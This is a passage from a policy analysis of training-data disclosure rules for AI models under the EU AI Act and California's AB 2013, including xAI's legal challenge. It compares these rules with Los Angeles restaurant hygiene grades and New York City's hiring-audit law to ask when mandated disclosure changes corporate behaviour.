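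- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of data mining;
- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Only the summary has to be public, so a developer can give regulators a detailed account of its data and publish a much shorter one. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" in scope but not technically detailed, and it is meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights.

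Developers of free, open-source models have to meet only the copyright and summary duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and the AI Office can also designate individual models as posing it. Developers of systemic-risk models have further duties under Article 55, including assessing and reducing the risks.

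The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market.

### What the summary template asks for

The AI Office published the template, a six-page form with three sections, on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns it into 242 measures of quality, such as whether the developer has given its name and whether it has given contact details. The count gives a rough idea of where the template requires the most detail.

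| Part of the summary | What the developer reports | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1: general information | The developer, the model, and the kinds of training data, such as text or images | 54 |
| Section 2.1: public datasets | Collections of data that anyone can obtain | 26 |
| Section 2.2: private datasets | Data that the developer licensed or otherwise obtained from others | 27 |
| Section 2.3: scraped data | What the developer collected from websites | 46 |
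| Section 2.4: user data | Data from people who use the developer's services | 14 |
| Sections 2.5 and 2.6: synthetic and other data | Data that AI models generated, which models generated it, and any remaining sources | 28 |
| Section 3: data processing | How the developer respected data-mining opt-outs and removed illegal content | 17 |
| The document as a whole | Whether people can find the summary, and whether it follows the template | 30 |

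The section on scraped data is the most useful to copyright holders. A large developer has to list the top 10% of the website domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. A national newspaper could probably find its site on that list, but an illustrator's small portfolio site would probably rank too low to appear. A novelist whose book someone else had uploaded to a large site probably couldn't find the book either, because the list includes only domains.

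The template requires much less information about licensed data. This protects the deals that developers most want to keep confidential, but competitors and regulators' outside advisers learn little about who has exclusive access to which data.

### The code of practice

The AI Office also published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The code explains how a developer can meet its duties under the Act. Every developer of a general-purpose model must still publish the public summary, whether or not it signs the code.

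OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta announced that it would not sign. According to the European Commission, most developers of models that pose systemic risk have now signed.

Signing the code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies; otherwise, it has to demonstrate compliance by other means. EUbusiness reports that the AI Office promised to work closely with developers in the first year, particularly those that adhered to the code. However, Blankvoort and colleagues soon found that signing did not lead the large developers to publish their summaries promptly.

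### The first five summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries using search engines and AI search tools, and checked developers' websites, technical reports and the material published alongside their models. By 12 January 2026 they had found five. They scored each summary 1, 0.5 or 0 on every applicable measure and gave more weight to the more important measures. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness counted towards a transparency score, and accessibility and ease of understanding towards a usefulness score.

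| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash, a Polish open collaboration | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Apertus completed every field and marked those that did not apply. Bielik's summary lost points because it referred readers to separate papers for its list of public datasets. Microsoft's document closely resembled the template in structure, but Microsoft had not labelled it as a summary under the Act and may not have intended it as one. In response to the question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

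These scores mainly measure how well a developer filled in the template. Blankvoort and colleagues could judge whether an answer was clear and complete, but could not inspect the training data to check whether the answer was true. Bria AI scored 100% for transparency in all six sections on data sources and processing, partly because the template requires little detail about licensed data, the only kind Bria AI said it had used.

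The overall scores also need some caution because Blankvoort and colleagues describe them as averages of the section scores, but the published section scores do not average to the published totals. Bielik's six usefulness scores, for example, average 83%, well above the 71% in the table. Recalculating all the averages still puts Apertus first and Phi-4 last. One person scored each summary and a colleague then checked the work, which is a weaker safeguard than the two independent scorers that the Foundation Model Transparency Index uses.

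Blankvoort and colleagues first searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none, although many large developers had released updated models since the duty began. This is the most important result, and it does not depend on the scoring. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, while Mistral did not reply.

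The companies had little reason to hurry, because the AI Office could not penalise anyone until August 2026. The developers with the most secret data and the most widely used models published nothing. Those that published were mostly small or committed to openness. Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative already documented their data for other reasons, so completing the form took little work and revealed little new information.

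It is unclear which of the six large developers have published summaries since January. The EU has no central register, and the Act requires only that a summary appear "in the same context" as the model, so counting summaries means searching each company's websites. No search as thorough as the January one seems to have been published since. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues examined more than five million records from Hugging Face in September 2026 and found only about 1,500 that mentioned the AI Act. Many of those covered who was responsible for complying, with little about how. The study is only indirect evidence about summaries, because a developer can publish one without naming the Act, and companies with closed models usually publish on their own sites.

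### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information and documents, obtain access to models for testing, require a developer to correct a problem, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that these powers apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, and that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine.

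The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, to more than 30 developers according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the AI Office, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build on other developers' models.

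The new powers may change less than they seem to. The Commission says it will turn first to "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which it had already been holding since 2025. The AI Office may also lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain judged the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

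Developers send their replies to the AI Office, not to the public. If the Office presses a company to publish a missing summary, outsiders will see the result. If it settles for a private explanation of the company's copyright practices, a rights holder who wants to bring a claim will know no more than in January.

### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 covers developers that offer generative AI to Californians, whether or not they charge for it, and has no minimum size or computing threshold. It applies to systems released since January 2022, and developers must update their disclosures when they substantially modify a system. It exempts systems intended solely for cybersecurity, operating aircraft, or national defence.

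Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) sets out the topics it has to cover:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose;
- the number and types of data points, with ranges allowed for the number;
- whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it;
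- whether the data includes personal information or combined information about consumers;
- how the developer cleaned or processed the data;
- when it collected the data and when it first used it;
- whether it used synthetic data.

The law became vaguer as it moved through the legislature. Shen and colleagues traced the changes, which followed objections from industry groups about feasibility, unclear terms and trade secrets. An early version required "a description" of the data. Legislators changed this to a high-level summary, allowed ranges instead of exact numbers, and narrowed the bill from all AI to generative AI.

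The two laws ask for similar information but differ in nearly everything else.

| | EU AI Act, Article 53 | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the public summary | A compulsory template | Whatever form the developer chooses |
| Further documents | Technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model | None |
| Deadline for older models | August 2027 | January 2026, for systems released since 2022 |
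| Who enforces it | The AI Office | No named agency, but probably the Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $2,500 for each violation, under the Unfair Competition Law |

### What developers posted in California

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted statements around the time the law took effect, a better record than the EU summaries had at that point. But OpenAI's short document lists only sources that nearly every developer of a large model could truthfully list: publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

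Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search and YouTube to Gemini. In it, the company acknowledges that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Anthropic, whose document is the most detailed of the three, attempts to address every topic in the law and includes some information on how it acquired and processed its data. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three documents is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

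*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok learned from one of their drawings. A good summary of the training data might include a dataset's name and when the developer collected it. The illustrator could then check whether the drawing was online at the time and in that dataset, but California's law does not require a searchable list of works.

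### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow. The next day it posted a limited summary of its own, which it said revealed no trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continues.

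#### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without fair payment, and trade secrets can count as property. Information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. xAI argued that a full summary would show competitors how it builds its models.

Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI had argued mostly in generalities. xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it did not claim to have any unusual dataset or distinctive cleaning methods. It may have been reluctant to describe its secrets in a public complaint, but a court cannot protect a secret unless the owner identifies it at least in outline.

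The other developers' statements also weaken xAI's case. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that if Attorney General Bonta accepts a statement as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that it would lose anything valuable by complying. But Bonta has not said how much detail he expects, and he declined to rule out action against xAI, which is why the judge let the company sue. xAI's best argument is that the law reaches back to 2022, because a company that chose its data before the law existed had more reason to expect that it could keep the details private. AB 2013 also has no rule like SB 53's that lets developers redact trade secrets.

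#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The outcome of a First Amendment challenge depends largely on which of three tests the courts apply.

| Test | What the state has to show | Who argues for it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling reason, and a rule drawn as narrowly as possible | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances without going further than necessary | Bernal applied it |
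| Rational basis | A reasonable connection between the rule and a legitimate purpose, where the disclosure is factual and uncontroversial | California |

Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny because the summaries help people decide which AI product to use, which makes them similar to commercial speech. He doubted xAI's claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. But he thought further evidence might show that high-level summaries have little use for important decisions, or that the law requires more than necessary. He concluded, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning on this point but not a likelihood.

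He rejected the vagueness argument for now. xAI objected that the law does not define "dataset", but it had used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argues that California had offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", which even Bernal considered insufficient on its own. California replied that giving the public this information serves "an important governmental interest", as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. The court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November.

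California's defences against the trade-secret and free-speech claims conflict. The state can more easily defeat the trade-secret claim if a vague summary satisfies the law, because a vague summary reveals nothing valuable. But to defeat the free-speech claim, it has to show that the summaries are useful to consumers, and a vague one is not. Requiring a summary in the EU's format might resolve the conflict, since that format gives copyright holders specific domain names while requiring little detail about licensed data or methods. However, xAI would have a stronger trade-secret argument against such a requirement than it has against AB 2013.

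Two of the court's other decisions suggest which disclosures it might let states require. In 2024 it sided with the social media company X against a California law requiring platforms to report how they moderate content (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024; the Chamber had supported X). In November 2026 it allowed California to require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360, *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). A company can measure its own emissions more directly than it can judge its climate risk. Most of AB 2013's topics are also plain facts, such as dates and sources, so the climate ruling is mildly encouraging for California.

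Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling under strict scrutiny in this case could also endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The campaigners it quotes think xAI will probably lose, though they joined the case on California's side.

### Three fallacies of data disclosure

Even if California wins, its law will still produce statements like OpenAI's. Shen and colleagues at Stanford argue that laws on training data tend to rest on three mistaken assumptions: that the required information serves the law's goals, that companies will provide it accurately, and that publishing it will change what they do. Two of the ten researchers also work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

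#### Whether the information serves the goal

Shen and colleagues matched each goal of data disclosure to the least information that would achieve it. They distinguish descriptions of a dataset from access to the data itself. The most limited kind of access is a membership query, in which someone submits a document and learns only whether it was in the training data. The table applies their analysis to the two laws.

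| Goal | Least disclosure needed | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn whether a model's data includes personal information | A general description | Partly, in the section on user data | Yes |
| Find out whether one's own work or personal details were used | A membership query | No | No |
| Judge whether the data represents a population | A large random sample or the full dataset | No | No |
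| Check that benchmark questions were not in the data | A description of how the developer removed them, or a membership query | Not required | Not required, though a developer could mention it under data cleaning |
| Check that data workers received fair pay | Details of who did the work and on what terms | No | No |

The problem is clearest with copyright, because it was a reason for both laws. An author learns almost nothing from a disclosure that a dataset contains some copyrighted material, since nearly all large datasets do. California legislators have considered a stricter bill, AB 412, which would make developers list the registered copyrighted works they used. In an article on Techdirt, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works to compare with a dataset. It also argues that only the largest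 companies could attempt to comply.

A membership query avoids that difficulty because the author supplies the work. It also gives rivals less to copy than a list of sources, provided the developer limits how many queries each person can make. It would still expose the developer to lawsuits, which may be the larger concern. "In the data" is also hard to define, since a search for exact wording would miss a translation or a paraphrase. Shen and colleagues see this as a research problem for computer scientists to solve before a law can depend on such queries.

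Neither law requires developers to report train-test overlap. This is a missed opportunity, because it would be easier to let people check whether the training data contains benchmark questions than to let them check for every book. The questions are few, many are public, and nobody needs to identify a copyright owner.

#### Whether companies comply accurately

Advocates often compare data summaries to the nutrition labels on food, but Shen and colleagues see those labels as a cautionary example. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court orders against misleading labels.

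An outsider with access only to a model usually cannot prove that a developer's summary of its training data is false. A model can learn from a book without ever reproducing a passage from it, and it can sometimes complete a passage that was not in its training data.

AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and provides for no audits. A private individual can sue only after losing money because of the missing disclosure, and even then cannot collect penalties. A truthful disclosure, however, can be expensive. If naming a source raises a developer's chance of losing a $100 million copyright case by one percentage point, the expected cost is $1 million, or 400 times the maximum penalty for a single violation. A court might count many violations, but a developer would still have reason to prefer a vague statement.

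The EU has an agency, the AI Office, as well as a fixed format for summaries and much larger fines than California. The Office can also request documents that would reveal a false summary, though it may have too few staff to read them closely. Large developers have treated the duty to publish summaries as something they could put off, so the most informative test now under way is whether the Office uses these powers to enforce it.

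#### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

Shen and colleagues give three reasons why even an accurate summary may have no effect. Most consumers cannot understand technical information about datasets. They may also have no better alternative, since perhaps every model that writes good news articles has learned from copyrighted journalism. Finally, companies can change their wording without changing their conduct. After American law required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, for example, more products listed sesame, because a company was less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted material similarly protects the company, because it is true whatever the data contains.

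Shen and colleagues therefore recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret them for everyone else. The EU template suits these readers, who can compare the same section across developers, better than California's free-form statements. Blankvoort and colleagues could grade five summaries only because a common form existed.

Orr thinks even a complete list of the training data's contents would leave out the most important decisions. Developers choose which pages their web crawlers visit first and which text to filter out, and research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, English-language institutional sources. A summary of the data does not explain these choices or show that the developer could have made different ones. The criticism is fair, but requiring developers to explain their choices would mean disclosing the selection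 methods that rivals most want to copy. A law that required explanations and opinions as well as plain facts could also be harder to defend against a claim like xAI's.

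## Restaurant grades and New York City's hiring-audit law

The AI disclosure laws in California and the European Union are too new to show whether publication changes what developers do, but researchers have studied two older disclosure mandates. In 1998, Los Angeles County began grading restaurants on hygiene and requiring them to display the grade, and both diners and restaurants responded. New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but researchers have found few of these audits.

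### Grade cards in Los Angeles

County inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but diners seldom saw the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county's supervisors voted for grade cards. From 16 January 1998, each restaurant received a card at its next inspection showing an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for the 80s, a C for the 70s, or the score itself if it was below 70. Inspectors start at 100 and deduct set points for each fault, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. One temperature fault can therefore lower a restaurant's score from 92 to 87 and its grade from an A to a B.

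In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) studied the change using inspection scores, quarterly revenue from tax records, and hospital admissions. Their main sample had 13,544 restaurants. Inspections were random, so restaurants received their first cards at different times. Cities within the county also made display mandatory on different dates. Before then, their restaurants received cards but could choose whether to display them.

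Mandatory display of grade cards raised the average inspection score by 4.4 points, or about 5%, after Jin and Leslie allowed for changes in the scoring rules. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had no effect on its revenue. Mandatory display raised revenue by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and lowered it by about 1% for those with a C. Average revenue was about $260,000 a year, so moving from a B to an A was worth roughly $13,000 in annual sales.

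Some of the rise in scores came from lenient inspectors. After the cards arrived, unusually many restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie think inspectors overlooked a fault when a restaurant was just short of an A. But points lost for faults in the building, such as poor ventilation, fell by 19%. Inspectors would find these faults harder to ignore, because a colleague could notice them at the next visit.

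Jin and Leslie's most influential finding was that mandatory display of restaurant grades cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by about 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading, and this result often came up in their debates.

### The 2019 re-analysis

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the hospital analysis and obtained similar estimates, but found another explanation. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s, apparently from contamination at a single egg ranch. Salmonella caused 61% of the foodborne admissions in the original data, and cases fell across the region as the outbreak ended. In 1998, cases fell 20% in Los Angeles County and 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did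 not grade restaurants.

Ho and colleagues then ran the original model as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. They found about the same "effect" there, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

They also found a flaw in Jin and Leslie's model, which used other digestive disorders as a comparison. The model assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but the two trends were very different.

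| Approximate change after grading began | Los Angeles County | Rest of Southern California |
|---|---|---|
| Food-related admissions | −17% | −17% |
| Other digestive admissions | +8% | +9% |

The two areas changed almost identically. But when the model is limited to a single trend for both kinds of admission in the rest of Southern California, it predicts a fall of about 5% in each. The fall in Los Angeles then looks unusually large, and the model estimates that grading caused a 24% reduction.

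The choice of comparison area also matters. When Ho and colleagues corrected the flaw but still compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, they found a reduction of about 18%. The reduction was no longer statistically significant when they used Southern California instead, or when they also counted campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) accepted that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that grading in Los Angeles might also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. The outbreak is a more convincing explanation, because salmonella cases were already falling in 1996 and Ho and colleagues found no significant sign of such spillovers.

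Grading may still have affected health. In the corrected comparison with Southern California, the estimated effect is zero, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness are too rare, and depend too much on outbreaks, for us to detect a modest improvement.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so it still seems that diners responded to the grades and that restaurants earned better ones. It is much less certain that the food became safer. The best remaining evidence that it did is the fall in building faults.

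### Why diners responded

A diner can read a letter grade at the door in a second, while it is still easy to go elsewhere. The restaurant doesn't choose the inspector, the date or the list of faults, so the diner has some reason to trust the result. Because every card has the same format, the diner can also compare restaurants.

Later research suggests that where people see the information matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports an experiment in which the review website Yelp displayed San Francisco's hygiene scores. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert about the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive a second one.

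*Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, though franchised branches tended to rely on the efforts of others. Grade cards still brought a significant improvement in hygiene, which reputation alone had not achieved.

It is less clear how much the improvement depended on making display compulsory. Where restaurants could choose, scores rose by 3.25 points, close to the 4.4 points under mandatory display. Jin and Leslie warn that these restaurants may have been preparing for a mandate they expected, so the rise may not be evidence of unravelling. Many diners also seem to have assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection, so a restaurant could hide a B without much harm to its business. A missing grade can also lead diners to underrate a good restaurant. In a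 voluntary grading system examined in *Incomplete Disclosure*, the better A restaurants often did not display their grades, apparently to set themselves apart from weaker restaurants that did.

Before 1998, a clean restaurant could have posted its inspection score in the window, but Jin and Leslie describe a market in which restaurants did not disclose their scores. They suggest that disclosure may not have been worthwhile without a standard format. If so, the county may have helped mainly by supplying a grade that diners recognised, and less by compelling restaurants to post it.

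The system needs a large staff. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the county carried out about 75,000 inspections in 2003. By then 83% of restaurants had an A, up from 58% when the programme began, so diners learned less from an A than they had at first.

### What New York City requires of employers

Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants. Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses such a tool in New York City to notify applicants, have an independent auditor test the tool every year, and publish a summary of the results on the employer's website.

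The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The impact ratio for a group is

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group.

If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The federal "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the employer may face a claim under other laws.

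For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide large differences among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, the tool has made men nine times as likely as women to get an interview.

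The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that ranks applicants by a tool's score alone must therefore publish an audit, while another that leases the same tool but gives its score a weight of 30% and an interview 40% does not have to. Outsiders rarely know what weights an employer uses.

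### The search for audits at 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an applicant could find the required information. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates or offered large internship programmes. They spent up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

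Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. If 5% of the 267 used a covered tool, nearly all of those employers had complied, but if half did, only about one in ten had. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

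The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. The employer may not use a tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have withheld an audit, sent its notice only to people who applied, or posted the documents where the students did not find them. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

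Employers have a reason to withhold bad audit results. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year by Wright and colleagues' calculation. An employer that thinks it has a 1% chance of paying the maximum would expect to lose about $5,500 a year by hiding an audit. If publishing a low impact ratio raised its chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case by one percentage point, it would expect to lose $20,000 by publishing.

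The published results fit this incentive. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, break that rule, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed an audit with two low ratios before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

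### What the published audits reveal

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

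In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The contrast with the earlier study is smaller than it seems, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if any one of them is low. Still, some employers do publish unfavourable results.

Many audits also give little information about the employer that posted them. An employer may use an audit based on data pooled from several companies, and readers often can't tell how much of the data, if any, came from that employer. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applications. In one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random.

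Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all of these applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, but the figure was still 28% when they assumed that the applicants with missing data resembled the others.

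*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also largely leave open how an auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers usually lease the tool from a vendor, so they and their auditors may be unable to examine the model or its training data.

Local Law 144 has led some employers to avoid automated hiring tools, which was not quite the intention. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers were doing so, even though the city was not enforcing the law. It is unclear whether applicants are better off, because employers do not have to publish the same figures for their human recruiters.

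### The comptroller's audit and 2026

New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one compliance problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints.

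The department had particular difficulty when employers disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. The department had relied on complaints, but applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain.

The department has promised to enforce the law more actively. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reported in April that the comptroller's 13 recommendations were pushing it to do so. Checking more websites would catch missing or incomplete documents, but the department would also need employers' internal records to establish whether the law covers an employer that has posted nothing. Wright and colleagues note that the law itself gives the department no power to seek such evidence.

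### How the two mandates differ

| | Los Angeles grade cards | New York City hiring audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides coverage | The county and its cities | In practice, the employer |
| Who measures | A county inspector, on an unannounced visit | An auditor the employer hires |
| Who reads the result | Diners, at the door | Applicants who search the website, but more often researchers and lawyers |
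| What silence means | Where display is compulsory, a possible violation that anyone can see | Any of at least seven things |

These differences all favoured Los Angeles, so two cases are not enough to tell which matters most. Los Angeles also had an easier task, since a kitchen is simpler to inspect than a hiring process. Still, the evidence on diners, employers and auditors suggests several conditions that a mandate should meet to change behaviour, and most of them do not hold for foundation models.

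**Outsiders can tell which businesses restaurant grading covers.** Restaurants are easy to recognize. By contrast, California's SB 53 applies only to developers who train models with more than a set amount of computing power, and developers rarely disclose how much they use. Coverage is clearer under the state's training-data law, AB 2013, which applies to nearly every generative AI system offered to Californians.

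**The company does not choose who measures it or how.** AI developers, by contrast, mostly test their own models and decide which results to report. An independent inspector would solve only part of the problem, because there is no agreed list of faults for models as there is for kitchens. Inspectors could more easily check simpler facts, such as whether a developer released the same model it tested.

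**People see and understand the result when they choose.** Benchmark scores meet this condition, which is part of their appeal, but system cards generally don't because they are long and sometimes appear weeks after the model. Someone who uses a model inside another company's product may never choose the model.

**The reader has a reason to care and an alternative.** Diners who avoid a restaurant with a C protect themselves, but a business that avoids a model because it could help someone build a weapon mainly protects strangers. Even a clear and trustworthy grade for catastrophic risk might therefore have little effect on sales. Grades for reliability or copyright risk would probably affect sales more, because the buyer bears some of the loss. Buyers also need a better model to switch to, and Shen and colleagues doubt that one always exists when it comes to training data.

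**The company can improve its result.** A restaurant can repair a refrigerator within days. An employer in New York usually can't change a vendor's model, but can stop using it. A developer can quickly write a better system card, but removing copyrighted books from a model's training data would normally require retraining the model.

A disclosure rule should make withholding a result worse for a company than publishing a bad one. Under New York City's hiring-audit law, however, an employer may be safer if it posts nothing. For foundation models, the penalty depends on what the developer withholds. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, but no law penalises a developer for leaving out its train-test overlap.

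Los Angeles County had more than 20,000 restaurants to inspect, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a regulator could spend far more time on each company than the county could on each restaurant. The regulator would still have to guard against the leniency that Jin and Leslie found at a score of 90, especially if one more point decided whether a company could release its model.

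## Rules that would reward disclosure

A company has a financial reason to obey a disclosure rule when

C < p × F + B.

C is the cost of complying, including any harm from rivals or litigants who use the information. B is what the company gains by disclosing, such as extra sales, p is the chance of a penalty, and F is the size of that penalty. Most disclosure laws try to change behaviour through F. Governments and buyers can also raise B, lower C, or raise p by making violations easier to detect.

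### The arithmetic of penalties

If a developer has an annual turnover of €20 billion and a 10% chance of facing enforcement, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be €600 million, and the expected fine for ignoring the rule would be €60 million. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so the expected penalty for ignoring it once would be $100,000.

If compliance costs €5 million in the EU or $5 million in California, and its only financial benefit is avoiding a fine, a company saves money on average by complying with the EU rule when the chance of the maximum fine is above about 0.8%. Complying with the Californian rule costs more than it saves even if the fine is certain, though a company may still comply to protect its reputation.

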